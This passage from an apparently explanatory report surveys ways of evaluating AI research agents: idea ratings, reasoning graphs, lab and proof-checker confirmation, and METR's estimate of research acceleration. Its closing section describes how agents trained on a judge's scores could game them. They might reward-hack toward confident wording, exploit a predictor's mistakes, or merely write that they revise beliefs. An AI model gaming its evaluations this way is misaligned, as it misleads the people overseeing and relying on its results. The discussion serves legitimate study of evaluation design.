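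The reviewers' comments suggest why. Those who read the proposals often assumed the method would work, while those who read the papers could see whether it had. One AI idea for more empathetic chatbots, for instance, did little better than simply asking the model to be empathetic. The agent also proposed studies that were too expensive. In six AI projects and no human ones, researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned evaluation by people. Leaving out those six projects did not change the result.

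Chance explains part of the drop. The AI ideas that people carried out happened to have higher scores than the agent's ideas in general. They led the human ideas by 1.17 points on expected effectiveness, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 in the full first study. If the excess was reviewer noise, scores from new reviewers would have cut the lead by 0.7 to 0.8 points without any experiments. But the AI ideas lost 1.83 points more than the human ones, which leaves about one point to be explained by the experiments.

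The people who carried out AI ideas also spent less time on them (94 hours against 113), although reviewers rated both groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the idea. Of the 66 people who signed up, 23 never finished, nearly all for personal reasons.

Both studies cover only prompting methods and one old model, so they provide little evidence about the ideas of current agents. Their findings about the raters should stay relevant for longer, because the raters were people. Scores for a proposal correlated only weakly with scores for the finished project, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was negative. Bao and colleagues also found that scientists tend to favour hypotheses close to their own. Both patterns make high ratings for an untested idea hard to interpret.

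### Do agents reason scientifically?

An evaluator can examine how the agent reached its final answer instead of scoring only the answer. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, models from 2024 and 2025. The full study has more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. Some domains, such as molecular simulation, mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, while others require it to work out something hidden, such as which metals are dissolved in a sample.

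For a sample of the runs, the team turned the agent's written reasoning into a graph. Each step was labelled as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and arrows showed which steps drew on which others. The team could then count patterns that philosophers of science would recognise.

| Pattern | Share of runs analysed |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| It gathers evidence and carries on without using it | 68% |
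| It states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| It revises a belief because a result contradicts it | 26% |
| It brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

These habits hardly changed with the type of problem. The team also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped with routine procedures, but on the harder problems the agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

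Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix this. In their statistical model, a language model's reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two scaffolds, both fairly basic and similar to each other, so their result doesn't show how much a very different scaffold would matter. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a more demanding scaffold that makes the agent record how each piece of evidence changes its belief in each hypothesis. An agent that only planned its work never recorded a belief and then revised it, but the agent using this scaffold did. This shows that a scaffold can change the reasoning an agent records, but not that it improves the agent's conclusions.

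The graphs also capture only what an agent wrote. Agents ignored evidence most often (82% of runs) in the procedural domains, where they performed best, and least often (60%) in the domains that required testing hypotheses. Some of these omissions were probably harmless, since a normal reading in a routine simulation may need no comment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the labels and was also one of the models tested, but on 25 runs its labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time. The lack of a human baseline is a more serious gap, because the team writes that human practitioners adapt their reasoning to the task but did not label any scientist's notes in the same way.

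The study gives good reason to distrust an untested answer from these agents. Its findings also fit the shadow evaluations, in which neither agent changed its basic approach after the first ten hours. But the team goes further and argues that the agents' process cannot justify the knowledge they produce. The process matters less if somebody else tests the result, since even a lucky guess is well supported once it survives a demanding test.

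### Laboratory confirmation

In biology and chemistry, the obvious test of a hypothesis is an experiment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports several experiments that tested hypotheses from Google's AI co-scientist. One task was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the system's 30 top-ranked candidates for testing, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

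Some of those candidates already had evidence behind them, so the team asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this cancer, and experts chose three. One, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while non-cancerous control cells needed 180. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold difference, but two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, well above the dose that affected the control cells.

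Unlike ratings, these results are evidence that a hypothesis from an AI system can be right. It is harder to say how much credit the system deserves for the three successes out of five, because people chose the disease, narrowed the list and ran the experiments. There was also no comparison group. Many drugs kill cells in a dish, and we don't know how many successes the oncologists would have had with five drugs they chose themselves, or with five chosen at random. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an audit of another AI system called Kosmos, shows how to make such a comparison. It compared a set of 12 genes that Kosmos had proposed as a predictor of patients' outcomes with thousands of random sets of 12 genes.

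Success in a dish also doesn't show that a drug will work in patients. Binimetinib, the leukaemia drug with the strongest result, had already shown little benefit on its own in a trial with heavily treated patients. The co-scientist proposed it for newly diagnosed patients instead, a use that remains untested.

Another of the co-scientist's tests resembles a shadow evaluation. Researchers had discovered how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between very different bacteria, but had not yet published it. They gave the system the question and a little background, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. This is impressive because the system couldn't look the answer up, although earlier publications could have contained clues. However, the researchers had already done the work of finding a question with an interesting answer.

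Robin, a 2025 system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Bisht and colleagues point out that people still specified the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success. A good laboratory result supports the drug candidate, but it doesn't show that Robin could have run the project alone.

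### Independent confirmation and uptake

When a second group reaches the same result independently, a hidden mistake in the original work is much less likely to explain it. Gusev and Bernal Neira give an example from mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had proved a new bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and an independent proof later reached the same bound by a different method. The skin-cancer example shows that repeating the first group's procedure isn't enough, so the second group should vary whatever it suspects, such as the data, the way of splitting them or the method of proof.

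Unlike reimplementation, uptake by other researchers measures whether a result is useful to anyone. But people can use a result without checking it. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the first two papers to study the proof took its construction as given. This was reasonable because a computer had already checked the proof, but it means the two papers are evidence of interest in the result and not further evidence that it is correct.

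Citations also take years to accumulate, and work can be cited often merely because it is easy to build on. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations. AI adoption was also associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics studied. AI may not have caused the differences in papers and citations, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. Even so, the analysis shows that individual scientists can receive more citations while their field as a whole explores less.

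### What a proof checker settles

If an agent writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a formal language, a computer can check every step within seconds or hours. The experimental sciences lack such a test. Bisht and colleagues contrast proof checking with materials science, where a standard calculation takes hours and gives only a rough indication of whether a material is stable, and trying to make the material can take months.

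On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the results cover roughly 9% of them.

Some results came without a formal proof. According to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026), OpenAI warned in its notes that these might contain errors. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One day is too short for anyone to read 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't establish an error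 rate. They do show how errors can spread when an agent's papers build on one another. A proof checker would normally have caught this error, because the false step would not have followed from the previous line.

A successful check settles whether the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. It leaves at least three matters to people.

Reviewers need to check whether the formal statement means what the paper says. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A theorem involving *a* − *b* may therefore be correct in Lean but differ from what a mathematician would understand by it. The proof can run to thousands of lines, but the statement is usually short, so checking the statement is much less work. Gusev and Bernal Neira list this check among the remaining tasks in the review of the fluid-flow result.

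**Whether the result is new.** A checker does not search the literature, and an old theorem passes as easily as a new one.

On whether the work matters, the OpenAI release had an advantage over agents that choose their own topics, because other mathematicians had already thought the problems worth posing. But mathematicians also work on problems for reasons other than solving them. In September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, signed a declaration that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark "is detrimental to the science of mathematics". Gusev and Bernal Neira don't think that aiming AI at famous problems is harmful in itself. Both sides of this disagreement assume that the proofs may well be right, which shows how much doubt a checker can remove.

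### Measuring the speed of research

Another approach is to measure whether a laboratory that uses AI makes progress faster, instead of evaluating individual papers. This is attractive because it measures the consequences of the agents' work. If that work were mostly worthless, it should not speed up the laboratory's progress.

The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They estimated how quickly Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared this with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises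 the method and figures.

| Estimate | Rate of improvement, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

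This is fairly strong evidence that AI is contributing something useful to research at Anthropic. It doesn't show how much of that comes from research agents working alone rather than from staff who write code with AI's help. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so the estimate has the same problem that this section began with, and progress on less clear-cut work could be slower. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily decide between them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

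Simpler measures of speed also have problems. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk from automated research. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited earlier research showing that people find such estimates difficult.

A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced software developers 20% slower. That result is now old, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with the attempt to update it. Many developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too small. Some participants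 also ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task had taken.

Producing results faster is also less useful if people can't check them fast enough. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work on six areas of science and engineering, and within weeks had more results than they could review in months. They had found no major scientific errors in the results they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

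### When the score becomes the target

Every measure in this report becomes less trustworthy once someone uses it to choose or train the agents it is supposed to judge. Selection alone has a predictable effect. Suppose a score is the sum of an idea's real value and an unrelated error, both normally distributed, and that real value accounts for a share *r* of the variation in scores. For the idea with the highest score,

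expected lead in value = *r* × expected lead in score

With 200 distinct ideas, the top score will be about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. If *r* is 0.2, as for a single conference review, only 0.55 standard deviations of that lead are real, and the rest would disappear if new raters scored the same idea. Adding more ideas raises the top score, but four-fifths of the increase is still error.

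A ranker can also seem valid on one kind of text and be close to useless on another, including the text it was built to select. In the first Stanford study, the team tested its ranker on 1,200 conference submissions that it had rewritten as proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the ranker picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have seen some of these papers and their outcomes in its training data. When the team used the ranker to tell the best new ideas in the study from the worst, it matched the human reviewers' judgments only 53.3% of the time.

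Unlike selection, training changes what the agent produces. Suppose an AI reviewer gives one extra point for a better experiment and one for more confident wording. If half of the agent's attempts have more confident wording and only one in fifty has a better experiment, most of the reward will be for wording, and the agent will mainly learn to write more confidently.

An agent trained on a judge's ratings may neglect whatever the judge overlooks. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI reviewers paid too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty. An agent trained to please them would probably write careful papers with unoriginal ideas. Bisht and colleagues also worry about training on human preferences, which they argue pulls a model's answers towards what most annotators find familiar. When they asked 12 leading models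 from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the answers were strikingly similar. This fits their explanation, but models trained on much the same literature might give similar answers anyway.

Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the outcomes of past experiments to predict which ideas will work, then using its predictions to reward the agent. Predicted outcomes are a better target than a reviewer's enthusiasm for a proposal, but an agent could still learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Someone would have to keep testing a random sample of the ideas, including some with low predicted scores, to check whether the predictions still held.

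Rewarding good reasoning has the same weakness. Ríos-García and colleagues propose using their tasks and reasoning scores as a training signal. An agent trained this way might learn to take contradictory evidence into account, or it might only learn to write that it is revising its beliefs. Either would raise the 26% in their table. To tell them apart, an evaluator could secretly alter a result halfway through a run and see whether the agent's next experiment changes.
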